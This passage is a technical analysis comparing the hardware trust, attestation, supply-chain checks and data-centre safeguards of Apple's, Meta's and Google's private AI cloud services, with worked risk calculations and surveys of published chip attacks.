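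The Secure Enclave's own read-only code (ROM) also had a flaw. Tsai (2020), in *Secure Enclave Exploit*, quotes a report that China's Pangu Team had found it and that it might expose private keys. At startup, the main processor sets aside memory for the Secure Enclave, and the ROM checks the boundaries of that memory. A mistake in this check could let the main processor write where it shouldn't. An attacker has to do this during startup because the chip locks the setting involved afterwards, according to AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users*.

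Since the A13 chip, a separate Boot Monitor has recorded a hash of the code the Secure Enclave loads, and the Secure Enclave ties some of its keys to that hash. Apple designed this to work even if the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM has a flaw.

Neither of these flaws still matters for servers, but usbliter8 shows that Boot ROM flaws are still being found. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Paradigm Shift built the exploit by combining a bug in the USB controller with a weakness in how the firmware configured the device. The attack requires malformed USB packets that an ordinary controller can't produce, so the attacker sends them from a cheap microcontroller such as a Raspberry Pi Pico. Within weeks, *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), from the forensic-tool maker Elcomsoft, extended the exploit so that an A12 would accept unsigned software.

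Trust caches wouldn't stop such an attack on a server, because it happens before the operating system loads. The attacker would need access to a USB connection and would have to restart the node in its firmware recovery mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the A14 and later chips don't appear exploitable and that usbliter8 doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave. The M1 belongs to the A14's generation, so the M series seems to be safe from usbliter8.

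If a node's chip had a similar flaw, an attacker who controlled the Boot ROM might be able to run altered software that attests as an approved release, and Apple would have to take the affected chips out of service.

**Undocumented registers.** Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without the owner doing anything. After taking control of the kernel, the attackers bypassed a hardware protection for the phone's most sensitive memory by writing to registers that Apple hadn't documented and its firmware didn't use. Each write required a custom checksum, which the attackers somehow knew. Apple blocked access to the registers in a software update.

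This case should worry a PCC user most. The attackers exploited a flaw in software that reads data from strangers, so they didn't need to touch the phone or install a program on it first. A PCC node also reads data from strangers with every request. Outsiders have no good way to find out whether newer chips have other hidden registers like these.

GoFetch is a side-channel attack on Apple's M-series chips. It exploits a circuit that tries to fetch data before a program requests it. The circuit sometimes treats a secret, such as part of a key, as a memory address and loads whatever is there, which leaves a trace in the cache. Schneier points out in *Hardware Vulnerability in Apple’s M-Series Chips* that this defeats constant-time programming, the usual defence against such leaks. Researchers from several American universities found the problem, according to Kaspersky's *Apple CPU encryption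 hack*.

SLAP and FLOP are attacks that exploit wrong predictions in newer Apple processors. These processors predict which address a program will load from, or what value it will find there, and continue working before the prediction is confirmed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain that an attacker can measure. A malicious web page could use this to spy on email content or browsing in Safari, according to *security vulnerabilities discovered in apple processors* (2025), an announcement from the German research centre CASA. SC Media's *Researchers uncover new side-channel attack methods on Apple chips* credits the work to Georgia Tech and Ruhr University Bochum.

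All three attacks need the attacker's code to run on the same chip, even if it is only a script in a web page. A PCC node has no use for a browser and runs only approved code, so an outsider can't simply start one of these attacks there. Code on the main processor also doesn't share a core with the Secure Enclave.

SLAC targets a language model running on the GPU, which is closer to a node's normal work. The CPU and GPU of an M1 share a cache. The attacker's program, which needs no special privileges, fills part of this cache with its own data. When the GPU processes someone's prompt, it pushes some of that data out. The program then reads its data again and times each read. A slow read reveals which part of the cache the GPU used.

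*SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered keywords from prompts with up to 94.8% accuracy and the model's responses with up to 88.9%. The tests used TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, which are far smaller than data-centre models, and it isn't known whether the attack works on the chips in PCC nodes.

If it does, the separation between programs on a node would be weaker. An attacker who broke into the program that decodes images, for example, might still learn words from other people's prompts through the shared cache. The attacker would first need to break in through software, and then make precise timing measurements without adding a new program to the node.

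### How much does a clean record prove?

The best reasons for confidence in Apple's design would hold even if nobody had ever tried to attack the chips. Apple's packaged memory leaves no place to insert an interposer. Fabricked exploited a step that AMD had left to untrusted startup firmware. Apple both designs the chip and writes the node's startup code, so it has fewer handovers of this kind to get wrong.

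The lack of published attacks is stronger evidence of safety the more thoroughly outsiders have looked for flaws. Let d be the chance that outsiders would have found and published a serious flaw if one existed. The absence of a published flaw then multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − d. The odds fall to a tenth of what they were if d is 90%, but by only 5% if d is 5%.

In the long run, d should be fairly high for the technology that PCC nodes share with iPhones and Macs. Anyone can buy the devices, and forensic companies and spyware makers have strong reasons to study them, although the spyware makers don't publish. No attack in the table is reported to have copied a UID out of a chip, which is mildly encouraging.

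But flaws in chips can take years to find. The flaw behind usbliter8 was in chips from 2018 and became public in 2026. The M1 came out in 2020, and researchers were still finding new leaks in it six years later. MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) reports that a team used Fractal, an operating system kernel written for studying processors, to find the first evidence that an attack called Phantom affects Apple silicon. Phantom exploits the processor's predictions about which code will run next, and earlier work on the M1 had missed it. A few years without a published flaw are therefore only weak evidence that a newer server chip is safe.

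Part of the delay comes from the secrecy of the design. Researchers usually study Apple's processors by modifying the macOS kernel by hand, which is unstable and hard to reproduce, and Apple plans to drop support for it. Xu and colleagues note that far less is public about Apple's shared cache than about Intel's. Before they could attack it, they had to work out how the M1 assigns memory addresses to parts of the cache. The usual method failed because the chip scrambles all 12 bits of the assignment. They developed another method, and their attack still exposed the prompts.

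d is much lower for the server-specific parts. Nobody can buy a PCC node. Apple's Virtual Research Environment only simulates the Secure Enclave, and Apple also adapted the startup process and kernel to run in a virtual machine. The environment is good for finding mistakes like the one Sentry found in darwin-init, but researchers can't use it to find a flaw in a real node's Boot ROM or to test how well the chip package resists physical probing.

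The bounty programme doesn't make up for this. Apple lists "physical or internal access" as a category, but the published reward table has no amount for extracting data from a node's hardware. Apple says it will consider any serious problem.

### What outsiders know about TPUs

Published research on TPU hardware mostly concerns the Edge TPU, a small chip that Google has sold for cameras and other devices. Researchers can measure one on a bench. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to work out the structure of the neural network it was running. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to protect existing Edge TPUs against such side channels.

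We can learn little about Private AI Compute from this research. TPUXtract steals a model's design, which matters to the model's owner, but a private AI cloud has to protect the user's text. A data-centre TPU is also a far larger chip than the one TPUXtract attacks, and it sits in a server full of other equipment. Still, the work shows that packaging the memory with the processor doesn't stop every physical attack, because a probe near the chip can pick up signals without touching the memory's connections.

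Researchers can rent data-centre TPUs from Google Cloud, run their own programs on them and look for leaks in software. They can't open the server, change its startup firmware or attach a probe, and neither could NCC Group's reviewers, who worked remotely. d is close to zero for these chips, so the lack of published breaks is almost no evidence that they are strong.

Google plans to install TPU 8tx in selected customers' own data centres. If the contracts allow it, this may give outsiders their first chance to physically examine one of these servers. However, that system uses AMD hosts, which Private AI Compute isn't known to use.

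## How is the hardware checked before it handles user data, and guarded afterwards?

Apple has published far more than Meta or Google about how it checks servers before they handle user data. It photographs the servers' components, requires staff from three teams to approve each batch, and pays an accounting firm to audit the process. Meta buys its processors from other companies and has adopted only some of the checks its reviewers recommended. Google gives each server an identity through its Titan chip, but little is public about how it inspects the machines in Private AI Compute.

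These checks matter because a genuine chip can sign the same attestation whether or not someone has tampered with the circuit board around it.

### Manufacture and transport

At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. The images should reveal an added or swapped part on the circuit board, but a change inside a chip would be harder to see. Apple then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple doesn't explain in its launch post what the switch does if someone opens the case.

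According to Tom's Hardware, Apple announced in October 2025 that servers for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) were shipping from a new factory in Houston. Their components could come from elsewhere, so Apple still has to check them.

An attacker could open a server on its way to the data centre and add a device. Apple's rules require a chain of custody, a record of who has held the hardware, for a server's entire life. When a server arrives, Apple checks that it is in exactly the same state as when it left the factory.

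Apple aims to make a large-scale hardware attack extremely expensive and likely to be discovered. Because it doesn't expect to catch every attack, it also relies on its anonymous routing to limit the damage from smaller ones.

Meta has less control at this stage because AMD and NVIDIA make its chips. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that a supplier could deliver compromised components, and that a dishonest supplier employee might misuse the supplier's signing system to install malicious updates. The defences Meta lists don't include inspecting hardware on delivery.

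Google designs its own server motherboards and installs the Titan chip's keys at the factory. If someone altered a server's startup firmware in transit, Titan's signature check should catch the change, but it might miss an added device that didn't change the firmware, such as a memory interposer. It isn't clear whether Google also photographs or seals the servers it uses for Private AI Compute.

Even Google depends on other companies here. Flashbots points out that one company may manufacture a cloud provider's hardware and another may run the facility that assembles it, and either could be a weak point.

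### Apple's certificate ceremony

Phones send data to an Apple-silicon node only if it has a valid certificate from Apple. Before Apple issues one, several of its teams compare data about the server from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple doesn't name the observer in its launch post.

The accounting firm EY audited this process for the period from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The resulting report includes Apple's description of the "ceremony" in which it issues the certificates:

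1. Staff confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit, the software that automates the ceremony.
2. The toolkit runs five checks on each node, and a node must pass all of them. The toolkit also asks each node for its software measurements and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log.
3. The toolkit prepares signing requests for the nodes that passed.
4. An offline certificate authority signs the requests. It keeps its keys in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign data without releasing the key.

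Every ceremony needs a quorum of people from three separate Apple teams, so one dishonest employee shouldn't be able to approve a machine alone. The quorum protects less against a decision by Apple itself, since all three teams work for the company.

The ceremony also includes a check that the hardware security modules haven't issued certificates at any other time. A certificate issued in secret could let an ordinary computer pose as a node. Because of this check, issuing one should leave evidence that Apple's staff and auditors can find, though phone users can't see it.

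Apple automates the ceremony with a toolkit because a single ceremony may cover thousands of nodes. A mistake in the toolkit could therefore affect thousands of nodes at once. To make such mistakes easier to find, the toolkit can run one check on one node and list the web addresses it queried, so that someone can repeat the check by hand.

Apple also concedes that its certificate authority is only as secure as the information it receives. If someone falsified the factory records convincingly enough, a compromised server could pass the ceremony even if every step were carried out correctly.

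### What the audit leaves out

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the year. This is good evidence that Apple follows its own procedures, and neither Meta nor Google has a comparable public audit of how it admits servers to its private AI cloud. But the audit doesn't show that the procedures would catch a skilled attacker. EY warns that controls of this kind may fail against design flaws in components, failures at a supplier, or persistent, technically advanced attackers.

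The report is a SOC 3, a short audit report that gives the auditor's opinion without the details of each test. It is meant for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its Security Research Device Program. Anyone else may read it only after agreeing not to rely on it, even though it supports a promise to the public.

Apple runs PCC in its own data centres and in shared facilities around the world. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide physical security for PCC. EY didn't test these companies' controls, but Apple reviews their audit reports once a year.

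Apple expects the three companies to approve each person's access to the data centre, review the access list every quarter, and remove a person's access within 24 hours of deactivating their staff or vendor record. The companies should also film the entrances to server areas and normally keep the footage for 90 days, so it might be gone if Apple discovered tampering six months later.

These ordinary data-centre precautions work best against outsiders. A technician with approved access would pass all of them, so Apple depends on the seal and tamper switch to protect the server from such a technician.

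The audited system requires each node to be "authentic, untampered Apple silicon". The servers Apple uses on Google Cloud don't qualify because they have Intel and NVIDIA processors, so EY's opinion provides no evidence about how Apple or Google checks them.

Apple issues a new audit report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. Its list of reports, dated 20 July 2026, has four entries, the latest for the year to April 2026. The next report, for the year to 31 July 2026, would be the first to cover any time after Apple announced its expansion to Google Cloud. EY signed the April report eight weeks after the period ended, so the July report would have been due around the end of September. It isn't clear whether Apple has published it or widened the audit to include the new hardware.

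### How Meta and Google admit a server

When a server first joins, Meta's enrolment process trusts whatever AMD chip the server has and can't detect whether someone has already extracted the chip's keys.

Hess and colleagues recommended a stricter process, closer to Apple's. Security staff and outside reviewers would inspect new hardware on arrival. Security staff would then watch the installation, put the server in a locked enclosure, and apply tamper-evident seals with serial numbers that only they know. Meta would issue the server a certificate containing its processor's serial number, and the phone would compare this number with the one in AMD's certificate. Meta would also publish all its own certificates in a transparency log.

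Meta adopted the public log but, as far as its white paper shows, not the rest of this process. It told the reviewers that publishing the chips' identities gives sufficient protection for now. The reviewers replied, more convincingly, that Meta's process still doesn't fully establish where the AMD processors came from or whether they are intact. Outsiders who read the list of chips can't check that each one is in a Meta data centre.

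The reviewers also recommended using only AMD processors from the Genoa generation or later. Researchers had published cheap attacks on the two generations before Genoa using voltage glitching, a brief disturbance of a chip's power supply that makes it skip or miscalculate a step. On Milan, one of those two generations, this let them extract attestation keys for any firmware version, including future ones, so a firmware update wouldn't make a compromised chip trustworthy again. Meta doesn't specify in its white paper which generations it uses.

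On Google's TPU servers, Titan's factory-installed identity and startup checks should keep a stranger's machine out of Private AI Compute.

NCC Group says that on the AMD servers in Google's service, Borg Prime checks that the right software is running in a genuine AMD enclave, but it doesn't make clear whether Borg Prime also checks that the chip belongs to Google. If Borg Prime doesn't, Google relies on its network controls to keep out someone using a key from a chip bought elsewhere.

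### Guarding a server while it runs

An attacker who reaches a server while it is handling requests can go after live data. Apple limits what one compromised node can read by having each phone encrypt its request for only a small group of nodes. The load balancer picks the group without knowing who is asking. If the service had 1,000 nodes and the load balancer picked 10 at random for each request, an attacker who controlled one node could decrypt at most about 1% of requests. Apple doesn't give the real numbers in its launch post, but it says the load balancer's choices can be audited statistically for signs of manipulation.

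Meta says it uses "industry standard physical security controls" in its data centres but doesn't list them. It gives more detail about its monitoring software, which records new programs, changes to the kernel, remote logins and activity by PCI devices, such as network cards and GPUs.

This monitoring might catch an administrator preparing a host for an attack. It probably wouldn't detect a memory interposer, because an interposer sits on the memory bus and doesn't appear to the operating system as a PCI device. Monitoring also works only if the people who receive the alerts are honest.

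Hess and colleagues suggested keeping the private key for a server's certificate only in working memory and having the power cut when the enclosure is opened, which would erase the key without anyone having to read an alert. Staff would have to investigate before giving the server a new certificate. Certificates would last about a day for the server and an hour for individual connections, so a stolen key would soon become useless. Meta's white paper doesn't mention such enclosures.

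Google's general security documentation describes several layers of protection around its data centres, including biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors. Google's custom server boards can also signal when someone tampers with a connector, but Google hasn't explained how a Private AI Compute server responds. A server that shut down immediately would protect users much better than one that only created a maintenance ticket.

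### When a server leaves

A server's chips still hold their secrets after the server leaves the data centre. An AMD processor keeps the fused secret from which it derives its attestation key, and an Apple processor keeps its UID. A retired server could therefore still identify itself as genuine unless the company cancels its approval or destroys the chip.

Apple's chain-of-custody rule also applies to retired servers, but neither its launch post nor the EY report explains how Apple revokes a node's certificate. User data is less of a concern because a node loses the keys to its data volume when it restarts.

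AMD can't revoke a single retired chip's certificate, but Meta might be able to block the chip with its own revocation list, which applies to everything Meta publishes in its transparency log, including server identities. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours, so an attacker who kept presenting an old list could delay a revocation by about a day at most. Blocking a chip this way works only if the software checking the server requires a valid log entry for the chip, and Meta's white paper doesn't make clear whether it does. Meta presents the list as a precaution against accidental releases and doesn't mention using it for old hardware.

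It isn't clear how Google handles the identity of a retired Private AI Compute server.

### How a chip elsewhere can answer for a server

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so a server in somebody's garage can pass the same check as one in a guarded data centre.

An attacker can get around a simple check that asks for evidence from the data centre in addition to the processor's report. Suppose the attacker has one server in a proper data centre and another in a workshop. The user connects to the workshop server, whose processor signs a genuine report about the approved software. When the user's device asks for proof of location, the workshop server forwards the request to the data-centre server and returns its answer. Both signatures are valid, but they come from different machines, and the user's data goes to the workshop.

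*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a proxy attack. The paper proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) as a defense, which ties the two pieces of evidence to one machine. The second comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component that records what a machine loads at startup and can sign that record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM.

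On a server that a customer rents whole, DCEA works as follows:

1. At startup, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host's software and records the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its Intel attestation.
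4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers and receives two signed reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the TPM. It checks that the Intel report names the right TPM key and that the measurements in the two reports agree.

In the earlier example, the workshop server would normally identify its own TPM, which the cloud provider hasn't certified. The attacker could try to make it use the TPM in the data centre instead. But the data-centre server would need altered host software to allow this, and the resulting change in its measurements should stop its TPM key from working. The verifier can also time the replies, since relaying messages over a long distance between the two machines causes a delay.

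Rezabek and colleagues built a DCEA prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. DCEA doesn't yet work directly with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks runtime measurement registers like TDX's. Flashbots suggests putting the missing hashes in the virtual machine's startup command line. That might suit Meta, whose launch digest already covers the command line.

DCEA needs cloud providers to give customers access to TPMs and support measured boot. Flashbots warns that some may refuse because this adds work and exposes details of their systems.

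### Intel's simpler alternative

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a cloud provider signs a statement that a machine belongs to it. POE is easier to deploy than DCEA but proves less.

POE uses a permanent identifier for each processor and another that the server as a whole generates when it first starts. An Intel-signed manifest links the two. A provider can therefore reset a server's identifier after maintenance and endorse it again, as long as the server's processors are still in the provider's inventory. An outsider can't obtain an endorsement just by resetting a different machine.

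Unlike DCEA, POE doesn't measure the host's software. The server's identifier stays the same through firmware updates, so the provider doesn't have to issue a new endorsement after each one. As a result, a malicious administrator could run an altered hypervisor on an endorsed machine without invalidating the endorsement.

Intel is still developing the system. On 23 July 2026, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney published a draft format for the signed statements in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum, has announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers a cloud provider needs to create an endorsement.

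Both proposals depend on the cloud provider's records being accurate. If someone steals an endorsed server and doesn't reset it, the server keeps its identifier and passes POE's check until the endorsement expires or the provider revokes it. A dishonest provider could also hand over endorsed machines without resetting them. POE therefore shows only that a provider claimed the machine at some point, not where it is now.

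### Do the three companies have an equivalent?

None of the three companies is known to use DCEA or POE, but each has a way of recognising its own machines.

| Servers | What identifies a machine | Who vouches for it | Does the phone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple silicon | Certified key in the Secure Enclave | Apple | Yes |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Entry in a hardware ledger | Apple | Not specified |
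| Meta | AMD certificate in a public log | Meta | Unclear |
| Google's TPU servers | Titan's factory-installed keys | Google | No |

Apple's certificates are the strongest of these protections against a chip from outside the fleet, because the phone itself rejects any node without one. They don't prove where a node is, either. A stolen node would still have its certified key, although the thief would have to avoid triggering the tamper switch and then find a way to receive users' requests. Flashbots notes that Apple's approach, in which one company controls the hardware from manufacture to operation, doesn't let outsiders verify the result independently.

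Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware for the servers on Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Apple could also get something close to DCEA by combining Intel's attestation with evidence from Google's Titan chip, if it ties the two reports to the same machine.

Google offers its cloud customers some evidence of where their virtual machines run. According to Flashbots, Google signs a certificate for each virtual machine's TPM that identifies the machine and the customer's project. Private AI Compute isn't known to give phones anything similar.

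Meta plans to provide proof of ownership for its AMD servers. Intel's endorsement scheme could in principle be used for this, since Flashbots found nothing in the scheme's design that only Intel could implement.

But DCEA and POE both assume that the owner of the data centre is a trustworthy third party. This makes sense for a bank that rents servers from Google, because the bank's customers can decide whether they trust Google with the hardware. If Meta endorsed its own servers, WhatsApp users would learn that their messages had reached a Meta machine. The endorsement would protect them from an outsider using a stolen key on a server elsewhere, but not from Meta, which is supposed to be unable to read their messages.

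## Who must be trusted in each design, and how far does one failure reach?

Besides the company that owns the server, users depend on whoever designed the chips, certified their keys, wrote the server's software and wrote the code that checks the attestation. The table shows who fills these roles in each deployment. Bold type marks a company with three or more roles in the same deployment.

| Role | Apple silicon | Apple on Google Cloud | Meta | Google |
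|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the chips | **Apple** | Intel, NVIDIA, **Google** (Titan) | AMD, NVIDIA | **Google** (TPU, Titan), AMD |
| Holds the keys that certify the hardware | **Apple** | Intel, NVIDIA, **Google** | AMD, NVIDIA | **Google**, AMD |
| Writes the server software | **Apple** | Apple, with **Google** on the host | **Meta** | **Google** |
| Runs the building | **Apple**, Digital Realty, Equinix, NEXTDC | **Google** | **Meta** | **Google** |
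| Writes the code that checks the attestation | **Apple** | Apple | **Meta** | **Google** |

Apple fills every role on its own servers, although three outside companies guard some of the buildings. Google fills at least part of every role in its own service. It also fills four of the five roles when Apple's service runs on Google Cloud, but Apple still controls which software its devices will accept there.

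flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise for servers that have no Secure Enclave, and whose software outsiders can't match to its published source code. Both points are fair, though Apple has promised to publish the compiled software too.

In all four deployments, the company that promises not to read the data also writes the code that checks the promise. Meta can't forge AMD's signature, but it could release a version of WhatsApp that accepts an invalid one. Researchers might discover this by reverse-engineering the app, probably after some people had used it.

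An independent checker would reduce this problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides third-party attestation for Google Cloud, as a neutral root of trust in addition to Google's own verification. Apple's service isn't known to use it.

### Relays and search engines

Users must also trust the relay that hides their network addresses. Dittmar and colleagues point out that this protection lasts only as long as Apple and the relay's operator don't share address information.

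In Meta's service, Fastly runs the relay and distributes the public keys that phones use to encrypt their requests to Meta's gateway. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that Meta signs these keys and the app checks the signature, so Fastly can't substitute its own. Because Fastly distributes the keys, Meta can't easily give one person a special key that would identify their requests.

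Fastly could try to send one person's traffic to a group of malicious servers. According to Meta, the attack would also require defeating the anonymous credentials and stealing the private key that only Meta's gateway holds. Fastly and Meta would therefore have to work together, or someone would have to compromise both.

Web search sends some information out of Meta's protected system even without an attack. When the model generates a search query to get current information, the query goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary infrastructure, which forwards it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But 500 characters are enough to reveal a medical problem or a person's name, so anyone who leaves web search on also has to trust Meta and the search company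 with whatever the queries contain.

### One company or several?

People who favour a single company argue that fewer parties can then fail. Suppose two chips both handle a user's text in readable form, and each has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that exposes it. This figure, like the others in the calculations below, is only an illustration. The chance that at least one chip has such a flaw is:

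1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%

If only one chip handled readable text, the risk would be 5%. Meta's service has the disadvantage of using two such chips, the AMD processor and the NVIDIA GPU. Apple's servers on Google Cloud also use two, the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU.

Combining several companies' products also creates more chances for mistakes than having one company design the whole system. Meta's early failure to verify its GPUs and the mismatch between its threat model and AMD's are two examples.

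The argument against trusting a single company is that it can act without anyone else's agreement. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that attestation would give Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

If Apple certified an ordinary computer as a node, that computer could claim to run a release already in the public log, so the log would show nothing unusual. In its launch post, Apple describes a public log for software but not for node certificates. Users depend on Apple's certificate ceremony, with its outside observer, to prevent such a certification.

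Dittmar and colleagues found a milder case in which Apple's servers didn't behave as documented. Apple says its system checks that the one-time token sent with a request came from the same device's longer-lived token. The researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac, and their requests still worked. They could also use the same one-time token between two and five times. These lapses didn't expose anyone's messages.

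A company that makes everything itself may also lack its competitors' experience with particular parts. Trail of Bits cites the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a GPU read the output of another program's language model. It affected Apple's GPUs but not NVIDIA's, and Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable when Trail of Bits wrote its review in June 2024.

Separate companies can limit each other's power. If Meta wanted an attestation for software that an AMD chip never measured, it would need AMD's help or a way to break AMD's protections. Apple and Google could certify a false server based on their own chips. But Meta owns the building where its AMD chips run, so its engineers could take as long as they needed to attack one. Meta also writes the app that checks the attestation.

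Adding a second company makes an attestation harder to forge if an attacker has to defeat both. But if both companies' chips handle readable text, it also makes a leak more likely, because the attacker can choose the weaker chip. Meta gains some protection from being separate from AMD, but much less from using both AMD and NVIDIA, because WhatsApp never receives NVIDIA's signature.

Spreading trust across several companies therefore seems better for protecting users from the service's own operator, and that protection is the main promise of a private AI cloud. Relying on a single competent company may protect them better against accidental flaws.

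### How much do two roots of trust add?

On Google Cloud, Apple requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors to support the attestation of sensitive components. If each root has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

This is 20 times better than relying on one root, but the two may fail for the same reason. Let c be the chance of a single event that defeats both. If that event doesn't happen, let q be the chance that each root fails on its own. Each root's total risk stays at 5% if:

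q = (0.05 − c) / (1 − c)

The chance that both fail is then:

c + (1 − c)q²

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | Chance that both roots fail | Improvement over one root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 0.5% | 0.70% | About 7 times |
| 1% | 1.16% | About 4 times |
| 2% | 2.09% | About 2.4 times |

Even a 1% chance of a shared failure removes most of the benefit.

A shared building makes such a failure more likely. The Intel processor and the Titan chip come from different companies, but they sit on the same motherboard, so someone who gets past Google's guards to attack the processor's memory can also reach the Titan chip's wiring.

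Apple's verification code could be a shared weakness too. If a bug made it accept invalid reports, it wouldn't matter that both chips were sound. Meta's reviewers found bugs of this sort in its phone software.

Google is an even bigger shared risk if Titan supplies one of the two roots, as seems likely. Google controls which Titan keys count as genuine, so it wouldn't have to break Titan to defeat that root. It also controls access to the Intel processor and could try a physical attack like TEE.fail. Apple could rely on both roots against an intruder, but only on Intel's against Google as a whole, and Intel doesn't promise that its processor will withstand physical attacks.

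### How much can one bad server read?

If Apple has N nodes of its own and each phone encrypts its request for m randomly chosen ones, one bad node can decrypt about m/N of all requests. In the earlier example of 1,000 nodes and groups of ten, that is 1%.

The bad node would normally receive only the requests it had to answer, about 1/N of the total, or 0.1%. To read the other requests it could decrypt, an attacker would also have to copy traffic on its way to other nodes. Encrypting each request for ten nodes makes it easier to find a free one, but it also lets each bad node decrypt ten times as many requests.

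A small share of requests can still affect many people. If the attacker can decrypt 1% of requests, someone who sends 100 while the node is compromised has about a 63% chance of having at least one exposed:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the attacker can read only the requests that the node receives, this chance falls to about 10%.

A bad node might also be able to link requests from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues found that the encrypted part of each request includes the phone's longer-lived token, which Apple issues for each user and device. The cryptography keeps the token from revealing the owner's identity, but a node that received the same token twice could link the two requests. The researchers also found a value in Apple's source code that links each one-time token to the longer-lived one.

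The request's text may identify the person anyway. Trail of Bits points out that a relay can remove a network address but not a name or street address in a prompt.

The m/N estimate also assumes that no attacker controls the load balancer. An attacker who did could include the bad node in every group, and phones would then encrypt all their requests for that node. Trail of Bits doubts that Apple's statistical audits would detect this, because such an attacker could also fake the statistics unless auditors collected their data from the network itself.

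A phone using Meta's service connects to one orchestrator at a time, but the orchestrator passes the message to a predictor, which can also read it. If Meta had 1,000 orchestrators and 200 predictors, with requests spread evenly, one compromised orchestrator could read 0.1% of requests and one compromised predictor could read 0.5%. Servers that handle everyone's text therefore need more protection when there are only a few of them. The same reasoning applies to Google's service, where each request also passes through several types of server.

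### What one stolen attestation key allows

A stolen attestation key can expose far more than one bad server, because it can sign reports for any number of false ones.

Suppose a service has 1,000 real servers and an insider adds 250 false ones to the pool that receives requests. If the service spreads requests evenly, the false servers receive 250 out of every 1,250, or 20%. The insider needs only one stolen key if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. Every false server would appear to have the same chip, but a phone that connects to only one of them wouldn't detect the duplication.

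A list of permitted chips helps, but how much it helps depends on where the key came from and whether the service stops several servers from using the same identity.

| What the service checks | Key from a chip bought elsewhere | Key from a chip in the service |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | 20% of requests exposed | 20% |
| The chip is genuine and on the list | 0% | 20% |
| The chip is genuine and on the list, and only one server uses it | 0% | 0.1% |

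The last figure assumes that the false server replaces the real one. An ordinary list can't ensure this by itself. Someone also has to compare the identities of all the servers and reject duplicates, which a single phone can't do.

For Intel processors, Rezabek and colleagues suggest basing the list on the Protected Platform Identifier, which is unique to each processor. The attestation report contains this identifier encrypted for Intel, so changing it would require Intel's help. They also propose a zero-knowledge proof, which could show that a chip belongs to an approved cloud provider without revealing which one.

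Apple's certificates serve the same purpose as a list on its own servers. If the load balancer counts each certified node once, copying a stolen key doesn't give the attacker a larger share of requests. With ten nodes picked for each request, the stolen key could still decrypt up to 1% of requests.

WhatsApp's rules can specify which categories of log entry a server must provide proof from. Meta's chip certificates already have their own category, so Meta seems to have most of what it needs to enforce a list, if it isn't already enforcing one.

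In Google's service, the key with the widest reach is the one that phones use to recognise the front end. All the front-end servers share it, so a thief who copied it could impersonate any of them and read any requests the thief intercepted. Google keeps the key in Keystore, so an attacker who took over a front-end server could use the key but not copy it. This is safer than putting a copy on every server, but it makes the service's security depend heavily on Keystore.

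The keys that certify other keys have an even wider reach. Someone with AMD's root key could create certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. WhatsApp has the matching public key built in, so Meta would have to update the app to stop it from trusting that key. A strictly enforced list of chips would help here too, because the fake ones wouldn't be on it.

### Court orders

A government could try to obtain data by ordering one of these companies to help, even if nobody had stolen a key.

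If a government ordered Apple to release software that copied users' requests, the release would need an entry in the public log and would affect everyone whose request reached a node running it. An order to certify a false node would be less visible. Apple's staff and the outside observer might notice, but the public might not find out.

The false node still couldn't choose whose requests it received. IronCore Labs, a security vendor, concluded that Apple couldn't target a particular person even if compelled to, although it could target a region. The protection is much weaker in a small region. If a region had 100 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them, one bad node could decrypt 10% of the region's requests, compared with 1% if the region had 1,000 nodes.

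A government order to AMD alone would achieve little. AMD could certify a key that the government controlled, and the government could use it to sign a convincing report for a false server. But messages would reach that server only if Meta's network sent them there. If WhatsApp also required the chip's certificate to be in Cloudflare's log, Meta would have to add the false certificate to the log, where researchers could find it.

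Intel alone couldn't hand over data from the servers Apple uses in Google Cloud, because Apple also requires a root of trust from a second vendor. It isn't publicly known whether any government has ordered a chipmaker to certify a fake server.

Google would need less outside help to comply with an order, because it could issue a false token for a modified front end. To pick out one person's requests, it would normally also need the relay's cooperation, though a timing attack like the one NCC Group (2025) described might make that unnecessary.

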